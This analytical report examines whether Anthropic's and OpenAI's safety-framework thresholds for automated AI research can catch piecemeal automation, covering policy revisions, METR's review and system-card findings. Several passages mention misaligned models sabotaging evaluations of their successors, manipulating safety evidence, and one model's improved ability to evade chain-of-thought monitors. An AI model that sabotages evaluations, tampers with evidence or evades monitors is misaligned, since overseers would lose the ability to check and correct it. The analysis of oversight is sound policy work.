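# Whether safety-framework thresholds for automated AI research can detect piecemeal automation

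## How AI research is automated piece by piece, and what the thresholds are for

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and to describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds.

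A threshold is the level of capability or effect at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or review. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), once a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A determination is the developer's published finding on whether a model has reached a threshold. Test scores inform that finding but don't settle it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores alongside all the other evidence and sends a recommendation to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each company writes its own thresholds, holds the evidence and makes the determination.

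### Why developers watch for AI that does AI research

Many thresholds cover harm that someone could do with a model, such as making a weapon or breaking into computers. Automated AI research is different because finishing an experiment sooner doesn't itself hurt anyone, and the worry is about what happens afterward.

One reason for the thresholds is that automation could make AI research progress too quickly for safety work to keep up. When Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, it explained that such capabilities could bring rapid, unpredictable advances and outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. OpenAI gives much the same reason. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research might speed up too but could still lag, because safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly when an AI system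 may be hiding its misbehaviour. They add that governments and other institutions already take years to respond to a new technology, and that faster research does not make them respond sooner.

The other part is that AI may come to shape its successors. A model that filters training data, writes training code and helps run the safety tests influences how the next model turns out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, influences the training of a more capable successor so that the successor is misaligned too, and sabotages the evaluations that would have exposed the problem. Nobody has observed a full cycle, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of automation inside the company, includes the possibility that today's rare misalignments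 could compound as models build their successors.

The first of these dangers requires AI progress to speed up, while the second requires only that AI do certain tasks. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the second could begin to materialise today, without an explosion in the speed of research. A company could therefore face it while its rate of progress looked ordinary.

Automation is not bad in itself, and Chan and colleagues also list ways it could improve oversight. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time checking results, though the paper notes that they could instead spend it advancing capabilities. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, leave detailed logs, and developers can monitor them more continuously than human staff would accept. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could also work on safety. Thresholds are meant to ensure that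 safeguards are in place in time.

### The tasks of AI research

"AI research" covers a good many different jobs. For the purpose of following automation, six are enough:

- choosing questions: which problems to work on, and which ideas deserve scarce computing power;
- designing experiments that would answer them;
- writing code, including the preparation of datasets;
- running and debugging: launching training runs, watching for failures and repairing them;
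- interpreting results, which includes deciding which results to trust;
- deciding what to train: which findings go into the next large model, and whether to scale up, pause or release it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a much finer breakdown in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the American database of occupations. The paper divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

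Piecemeal automation means AI takes over AI research one task at a time, while people do less and less of it. It has no obvious start date, and no single event marks its completion. At Anthropic, by its own account, people first copied short snippets of code out of chatbots, then agents began to edit whole files, and now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Each step changes the work left for people. Once Claude writes the code, engineers review it, and once Claude writes faster than they can review, review becomes the bottleneck. That gives the company a reason to automate review too, and Anthropic already has an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes to its code. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies along this path, because each task people still do holds them back more as the other tasks speed up.

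So far the takeover is very uneven. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some staff at leading companies now delegate all of their coding, and yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The team behind an openly released model for mathematics and search found a similar split in its own work. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine of the main contributors each rated eleven kinds of task on a five-level scale of autonomy. Running experiments came out at level 4. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm came out at level 2, and only one of the 99 individual ratings was a 5. These are a small team's opinions of its own work, but the records of a much larger laboratory point the same way. When OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by Epoch AI's categories,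 for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it found that every category had grown between January and August 2026 while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. (A decision takes fewer words than a program, so a count of output will understate planning somewhat.)

The boundary is moving quickly, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. They take this to mean that important decisions are increasingly passing to AI, but the figure alone does not show that, since on Epoch AI's scale a person still approves the output of work that AI leads. The figure also does not show how that work is distributed. AI might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or nearly all of the tasks in a quarter of the projects. In the second case, there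 would be much more reason to worry about what AI could do without its supervisors noticing.

### Share of tasks, labour multiplier, rate of progress

Discussions of automated research often slide between three quantities, and a good deal of confusion about the thresholds comes from treating them as one.

The share of tasks delegated to AI shows who does the work, but not how much faster the work goes. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. That does not mean Anthropic was working five times faster, because writing code is only part of the job and somebody has to check what the agents produce. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace.

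The labour multiplier is how many times faster researchers get through their work with AI than without it. It is harder to observe than the share, because nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without AI. Figures on agent activity are a poor substitute because they measure the effort agents put in rather than the time researchers save. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but a day of agent effort may replace a week of a researcher's time or produce something the researcher discards. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research probably will not rise as fast as such figures, since the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

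The rate of progress is how fast the capabilities of models improve, and it depends on computing power as well as research labour. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power behind a model triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Now suppose that AI doubles the speed at which researchers improve their methods, while the supply of chips grows as before. Methods become 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective, computing power still triples, and the total gain is 27 times. That is a year and a half of normal progress in one year, so the overall rate has risen by only half. Doubling research labour may raise it by even less, because experiments have to wait for the same chips.

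The inference fails in the other direction too. A company that buys far more chips can speed up its progress without automating anything.

### Three kinds of trigger

The thresholds for AI research come in three kinds, and a single framework may combine them.

AI meets a replacement trigger when it could do the whole job of a researcher, a team or a research staff. To meet one of Anthropic's triggers, for example, the models would have to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost.

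AI meets an acceleration trigger when progress becomes much faster than an earlier rate that the developer states as its baseline. In OpenAI's example, a new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

An assistance trigger is much easier to meet, because AI only has to help each researcher as much as a human assistant of a stated level would. OpenAI sets that level at a very capable mid-career research engineer.

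Each kind of trigger corresponds to a different one of the quantities above. An acceleration trigger depends on the rate of progress, and an assistance trigger depends roughly on the labour multiplier. A replacement trigger depends on the share of tasks AI could do, but it is met only when AI could do all of them. None of the three responds directly when AI's share of the work rises from a tenth to a half, or from a half to nine-tenths, which is the range where piecemeal automation takes place.

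### What it takes to detect piecemeal automation

A threshold detects piecemeal automation if AI meets it early enough for the attached safeguards to matter, and if the developer can show, with the evidence it has, that AI has met it. A threshold low enough to catch any use of AI would easily satisfy both conditions, but it would also cause false alarms, which are disruptive. OpenAI, for example, has committed to halt further development at its highest self-improvement threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason, as well as a commercial one, to set thresholds high.

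A threshold can fail in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

AI may never meet a replacement trigger. Anthropic sketches a future in which AI does most of the work of development while people still set directions and judge results, and in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. If people keep those tasks because AI is still bad at them, the trigger stays unmet no matter how little else they do. Better measurement would not help, because the trigger tests for the wrong thing.

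AI may meet a threshold too late. OpenAI describes its acceleration trigger as a lagging indicator. Faster progress has to last for several months before it counts, so the company learns that it needed safeguards only after the need arose. Replacement triggers can also be late. Epoch AI points out that, on some definitions, an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, could start well before AI fully automates research. Safeguards also take time to build. For automated research, Anthropic recommends, among other things, security strong enough to keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, and no company can put that in place within a week of determining that a threshold has been met. The remedy is to set a lower or earlier threshold.

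Even if the threshold is set at the right level, the developer may lack the evidence to recognise when AI has met it. Chan and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, so developers learn little from them about tasks such as choosing research ideas. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from 2026, argues that OpenAI's acceleration trigger has no working definition of a "generational improvement" and no measure for comparing one release with another. Anthropic concedes that its own threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

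Waiting also makes it harder to recognize that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic warns that by the time AI can automate research, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. A developer that waits until then to decide may have to rely on evidence that the models under assessment helped produce. Anthropic advises considering carefully whether those models have manipulated that evidence.

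## Anthropic: replacing the research staff or doubling the rate of progress

AI meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it can either replace the research staff or double the rate of progress. Both are high bars. Until February 2026, the company also had a lower threshold, for AI that could do the job of a single junior researcher. It dropped that threshold in the same month that it reported how hard it had become to show that its models didn't meet it.

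### The two levels of March 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defined two levels of automation. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who worked remotely. AI would reach AI R&D-5 if it caused "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling counts better methods as extra computing power, so a method that halves the computation needed for a result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold and improvements after the main training run another threefold. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year. To reach AI R&D-5, the world's most capable model had to make two years of this progress in one, a gain of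 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

Anthropic set a checkpoint below both levels that it could test directly. A model passed if it could carry out, on its own, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. As long as models failed, Anthropic treated both levels as ruled out. Once a model passed, Anthropic would begin testing for the levels themselves and aim to have stronger security nearly in place. If it could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a level, it would act as though the model had reached it.

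AI R&D-4 still required a model to be able to replace a junior researcher, so a model that wrote all of that researcher's code but couldn't manage a project would not have met it. But a junior researcher does far fewer kinds of task than a whole research staff, and seldom chooses the questions or decides what to train. Piecemeal automation would therefore reach AI R&D-4 well before AI could replace the whole staff.

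Anthropic still found the level hard to judge. It ruled that Claude Opus 4 had not passed its autonomy threshold based on internal evidence that METR later saw but the public did not. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 either, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore decided to write the sabotage risk report that AI R&D-4 required for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the level. Its staff had already published a pilot report in October 2025 as practice for a threshold they believed no model had yet reached (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). This was a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody could measure well, because the safeguard did not depend on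 first settling whether a model had crossed it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination and replaced the two levels with a single threshold. Anthropic explains its new approach by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a reason not to promise to pause alone, but not a reason to have fewer thresholds. Without AI R&D-4, there is a large gap between everyday use of AI in research and the next threshold.

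### The threshold in version 3.4

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development, robotics and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because its models are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to assess.

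AI meets the replacement trigger if Anthropic's models could substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". For example, if the research staff cost $500 million a year, models that could do all the same work for $2.5 billion would count. The cost allowance brings the trigger forward, since Anthropic would have to act while people were still cheaper. The trigger depends on what the models could do, so AI can meet it without anyone losing a job. The drawback is that Anthropic has to judge a hypothetical, because no company stops its researchers from working for half a year to test whether models can replace them.

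The trigger also comes late. If AI could do the jobs of 990 researchers out of 1,000, it still wouldn't have met it.

The acceleration trigger is more complicated. AI meets it when all of the following hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has actually seen without them, sustained over at least three generations of models.
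- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling is steeper than it sounds. In the example in Anthropic's footnote, a year at double the rate has to bring an 81-fold gain instead of the usual ninefold one. If computing power still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, and since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of better methods in one. AI would have to triple the pace at which methods improve in order to double the rate of progress as a whole. (With the growth rates in the March 2025 policy, the same calculation gives about 2.7 times.)

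Readers of version 3.0 had been unsure whether Anthropic meant doubled progress or doubled productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, clarifies that it meant progress. That is harder to achieve, since experiments still have to wait for chips, and researchers' productivity may therefore have to more than double.

However, an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. As AI takes over one task after another, Anthropic can project the trend and determine that the threshold has been met before models start improving faster. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it found that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The threshold can therefore work as an early warning, but only if the forecast is good and the people making it are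 willing to act on it.

The condition about causes is fairly easy to satisfy, since Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that automation contributed substantially. AI R&D-5 had no such condition, so under the March 2025 wording a developer could in principle have met it just by buying an enormous number of chips.

The baselines are harder to establish. Nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving today without AI's help, and the longer researchers work with AI, the less anyone knows about how they would work without it. Anthropic can look up the fastest past rate in its own records, but it still has to decide when AI's contributions became "significant" and how to compare models that are several generations apart. Outsiders can check less than they could in 2025. AI R&D-5 included a figure, roughly 1,000-fold in a year, that they could have crudely checked using estimates of computing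 power and algorithmic efficiency. Version 3.4 has no such figure, since the ninefold year in its footnote is only an illustration.

### The July 2026 change

Anthropic has changed what counts as normal progress twice in 2026, once in April and once in July.

| Version | Whom AI would have to replace | What progress would have to be double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | One entry-level, remote researcher | The average rate from early 2018 to early 2024 |
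| 3.0 (February 2026) | Large, top-tier research teams | The rate from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | That expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without significant AI contributions |

The July revision settled a question that had come up in discussion at Anthropic. Under the revision, AI has not crossed the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools.

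Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some scale of capability, their fastest rate before AI began to help with research. Good ideas then become harder to find, and without AI the models would gain only 5 points a year. With AI doing much of the research, they gain 10. The company satisfies the condition on speed under version 3.1, because it has doubled the expected rate, but not under version 3.4, which would require 20 points a year, double its fastest rate before AI. AI now contributes as much to progress as everything else combined, even though the models are improving no faster than they did before AI began to help.

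In the same July revision, Anthropic began requiring that further acceleration seem likely. The April version required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that it intends the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, which then speed it up further. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, and continues to do so, there is a good case that progress will stay at its present pace rather than accelerate.

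This is a reasonable position on the danger that progress will outrun safety work. If models improve no faster than they used to, the people who test and regulate them have as much time as before. The second baseline also makes false alarms less likely, because Anthropic no longer has to raise the alarm based only on an estimate of how slowly AI would have progressed without automation. Such an estimate can be wrong by a wide margin.

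However, the slowdown may not last. If progress without AI has slowed because chips are scarce, and the shortage then ends, the overall rate could jump within one generation of models because AI's contribution is already in place. An expected doubling counts, but Anthropic could predict this one only if it had already been measuring AI's contribution separately, since the overall rate would not reveal it.

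The change does more harm when the aim is to detect piecemeal automation, because AI could take over most of the work while the overall rate of progress hardly moves. Version 3.1 left room to count such a case if AI had doubled progress relative to what people could have managed without it, but version 3.4 rules that out. Anthropic's reason for the change also doesn't address the danger that misaligned models will shape their successors, which doesn't depend on how fast research moves.

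Anthropic covers some of that danger with a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. AI meets it when a company relies heavily on models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and are able to act independently and deceptively enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where models could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. Piecemeal automation could therefore meet this threshold even if the rate of progress did not change. The recommended safeguards are narrower than those for automated research because they address sabotage by the models but not the theft of models by hostile states or the misuse of models by a company's own leadership.

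### What follows from crossing

A model that crosses the threshold for automated research counts as "highly capable" in Anthropic's terms, which can oblige the company to obtain an outside review. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose and its safeguards against them. If a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", at least one external reviewer must examine it. A report is significantly redacted if Anthropic has removed so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy, can each decide that a report meets this definition.

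The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days, including its view of whether the redactions were justified. The Trust can also request a review even if no threshold has been crossed, and Anthropic hopes to make outside review routine.

Crossing the threshold also triggers a set of industry-wide recommendations. In Anthropic's view, a developer should then make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states and malicious insiders such as its own chief executive, will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these standards unilaterally. It promises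 to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case for safety, and it has yet to match them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it reached the next level without adequate safeguards.

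Anthropic can start its own preparations before a threshold is crossed. By April 2026 it had launched research projects aimed at unusually strong security. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems. These logs could show quite precisely which tasks had passed from people to models.

The milder consequences weaken the case for a high threshold. Anthropic had good reason to avoid false alarms when one meant halting development, but a false alarm now means, at the least, that an outside organisation reads an unredacted report, which is a small burden by comparison. Anthropic allows in its policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. It had two thresholds in 2025, the checkpoint and AI R&D-4, but by December 2026 it had not added any new ones for automated research.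 The closest rule requires a Risk Report to cover, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That rule does not necessarily cover a model that does most of a project under human supervision.

### The February 2026 Risk Report and METR's objection

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February and the first under the new policy, Anthropic applied its threshold to Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, which already did a good deal of research work. The company judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low, on the grounds that the model was "not at (or very close to)" being able to fully automate research. Anthropic thought this enough to settle the matter for the time being, so that part of the report didn't discuss how the company's staff were actually using the model.

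The tests gave only limited support. The model solved about 21 of 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set, so that set could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. For another internal set, Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613.

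That left a survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of work on the software and tools around the model had a better than even chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the report, none of them thought so. They found that the model couldn't manage week-long, loosely defined tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their median estimate of how much the model increased their productivity was 100%.

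This argument is sound on replacement, because a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace the entire staff, but it is little evidence about acceleration. A median gain of 100% means that the typical respondent felt twice as productive, which is a labour multiplier of two, and Anthropic did not address this in its risk assessment. Its only evidence on the pace of progress was a comparison of successive models by how much extra computing power the older one would have needed to match the newer one. Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

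METR reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's finding. The objection that matters most for piecemeal automation is that showing AI can't fully automate research does not show that it can't dramatically speed research up. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs all the experiments and analyses all the results, while people remain in charge of the overall direction. Progress could still accelerate massively in that case, but a developer that asked only about full automation would not detect this.

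METR found the survey weak as well. The most reassuring answer available was that a drop-in replacement was unlikely (below 50%), so a respondent who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero. Staff knew from the title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then counted all 16 as saying no, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR, which has run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, also doubted that people can judge such effects accurately.

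Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use without any credible report that it had automated an important field. METR added that on the evidence in the Risk Report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. The absence of public reports is good evidence against full automation, but it has much the same weakness that METR had criticised, since a company could speed up its own research considerably without anyone outside hearing of it. METR had also seen some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration, which readers of the public documents cannot assess. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not do so or redact anything.

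METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report evidence that would change sooner, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on different research inputs.

According to METR, Anthropic responded by correcting the account of the survey. METR dropped two complaints from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered, and to specify that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Neither correction addressed acceleration before full automation, and METR kept its objection on that point. By August, Anthropic was assessing the pace of progress directly. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic judged the pace had not yet doubled, though with less confidence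 than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

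## OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher, then self-improvement

OpenAI has a lower threshold of the kind that Anthropic dropped. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for "AI self-improvement". AI meets the first, High, when it helps each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a good human assistant would. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models had met it. High is well suited to detecting piecemeal automation, because AI can meet it without being able to do anyone's whole job. But OpenAI has judged whether models meet it largely by test scores, which don't measure how much help researchers are getting.

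### High and Critical

In version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI defines High as an impact equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. It can also reach it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

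Fivefold is far above Anthropic's doubling. On the growth rates in Anthropic's illustration, doubling the overall pace takes three normal years of better methods in one, and quintupling it takes nine. (The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts generations of models rather than multiples of computing power.)

OpenAI has promised to halt development at Critical, but at High it only has to bring its security controls up to a set standard. High is meant to be an early warning, since OpenAI describes it as the point by which the company needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards during development for any model it expects to reach Critical.

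### How much help is an assistant's worth?

Google DeepMind's thresholds, like Anthropic's, depend on faster progress or full automation. Only OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much AI helps the people still doing the work, and that help adds up task by task. If AI saves a researcher two hours a day of debugging, an hour of preparing data and an hour of plotting results, all four hours count toward High, even if the AI can't tell a good research idea from a bad one. If the assistant in OpenAI's definition does as much work as the researcher, AI would meet High after taking over roughly half of the work, and Critical only after taking over nearly all of it.

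The fixed 2024 baseline is also useful because small improvements add up when measured against it. A developer that compares each model only with the last one may never see a change large enough to act on.

However, OpenAI doesn't define "equivalent" in the framework. It could count hours saved, experiments finished or improvements that make it into the next model, and these measures can give different results, for instance when experiments have to wait for chips. It is also unclear how to average over "every" researcher. Someone who writes code all day may have the equivalent of three assistants, while a colleague who mostly reads and thinks has none. OpenAI also assesses one model at a time, but its researchers can use several together, so two models that each fall short of High could jointly exceed it.

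The procedure for reaching a finding makes this worse. Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on each model, with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. These are scores that would suggest the model has reached a given level. If the model scores below the thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't High and recommend no further action. The group can order a deeper investigation but doesn't have to. OpenAI can therefore settle a question about how AI affects its own staff using only tests in which the model works alone.

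### The findings of 2026

OpenAI publishes its findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the card for GPT-5.5, which came out in spring 2026, OpenAI stated that its evaluations ruled out High for "GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model. That paragraph doesn't mention GPT-5.5. OpenAI presumably copied it from an earlier card and meant it to cover both models, but this is a careless way to record a safety finding.

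OpenAI makes a more important slip in the same paragraph when it restates High as being "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". This changes the trigger from assisting researchers to something close to replacing them. A model could save every researcher half a day's work and still be unable to do an engineer's job, for example because it loses track of long projects. That model might well be High under the framework's wording, but it isn't under the card's.

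OpenAI relied on four evaluations:

- Monorepo-Bench, in which models reproduce changes that people made to a large internal codebase. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the models OpenAI compared it with.
- MLE-Bench, a set of 30 machine learning competitions in which success means at least a bronze medal. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- A research debugging test made up of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5%, not significantly better than its predecessor.
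- OpenAI-Proof Q&A, made up of 20 problems that had each held up a major project at OpenAI for at least a day. The best of the three models scored 5.8%.

The last result is weaker evidence against High than it seems. These problems had stumped whole teams for more than a day, so a mid-career engineer might also have solved very few of them. By September, OpenAI had dropped the test after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions. It also replaced Monorepo-Bench because models were getting close to the maximum score.

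OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. OpenAI introduced a new set of five evaluations with that release and used them again for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra scored 78.05% on the research debugging test, equivalent to 32 of 41 bugs, which was still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

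So the threshold on that test must be higher than 32 out of 41, which is a demanding standard for an assistant. OpenAI's researchers had fixed all of these bugs, but they knew the experiments and could take days. An engineer who joined the project as an assistant would probably not have fixed every one alone. In discussing the test, OpenAI gives no human score for comparison and doesn't explain how it set the threshold. It gives more detail about biology in the same card. For one protein prediction test, it gives the indicative threshold (0.60) and explains that a survey of 14 outside experts informed it.

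The other four evaluations cover different parts of the job:

- writing efficient low-level code for OpenAI's own chips;
- shortening the training of a small language model on a single GPU, where the best human solution scores 72.38%;
- choosing the data and methods for further training of small open models, with one GPU and five hours;
- competing in 72 machine learning problems, many of them new.

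OpenAI reported that Astra performed strongly on the first test and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the second. It cautioned that the second test doesn't show that a model can design and carry out a frontier training run. That is a good reason to doubt that Astra had reached Critical, but it has little bearing on whether Astra had reached High, because a research assistant can be very useful without being able to run the company's largest project.

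The finding changed on 17 November, when OpenAI determined in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra met High and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first model it is "deploying externally" to meet the threshold. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier. This matters because OpenAI's researchers can use a model before the public does, and the framework covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

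An outside test suggests that the models on either side of OpenAI's High threshold differ modestly in capability. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, contributed by about 60 AI researchers. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, such as 100% accuracy, and the benchmark measures how much of the gap between them a model closes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had placed below High, closed 25 to 26% of the gap on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, and Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. The results fit the view that GPT-6.2 Astra is High but not Critical. They also suggest that when a model became High depended a good deal on where OpenAI had drawn the line.

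The High rating added little to OpenAI's obligations. The only safeguard listed for it is a security standard that OpenAI also requires for models rated High in biology, as GPT-5.5 already was. OpenAI reports that it nonetheless strengthened its internal safety and security for the GPT-6.2 models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra was High "rather than dodging", but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. According to the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers need those monitors to work if a model is helping to build its successor.

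### What OpenAI was reporting about its own research

OpenAI's public statements described much more progress toward automation than its findings under the framework did. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a June document in which OpenAI told policymakers that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems. In the framework, OpenAI explains that it has a High threshold because reaching it suggests "AI self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate". These are nearly the same claim, but OpenAI later found both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra below High.

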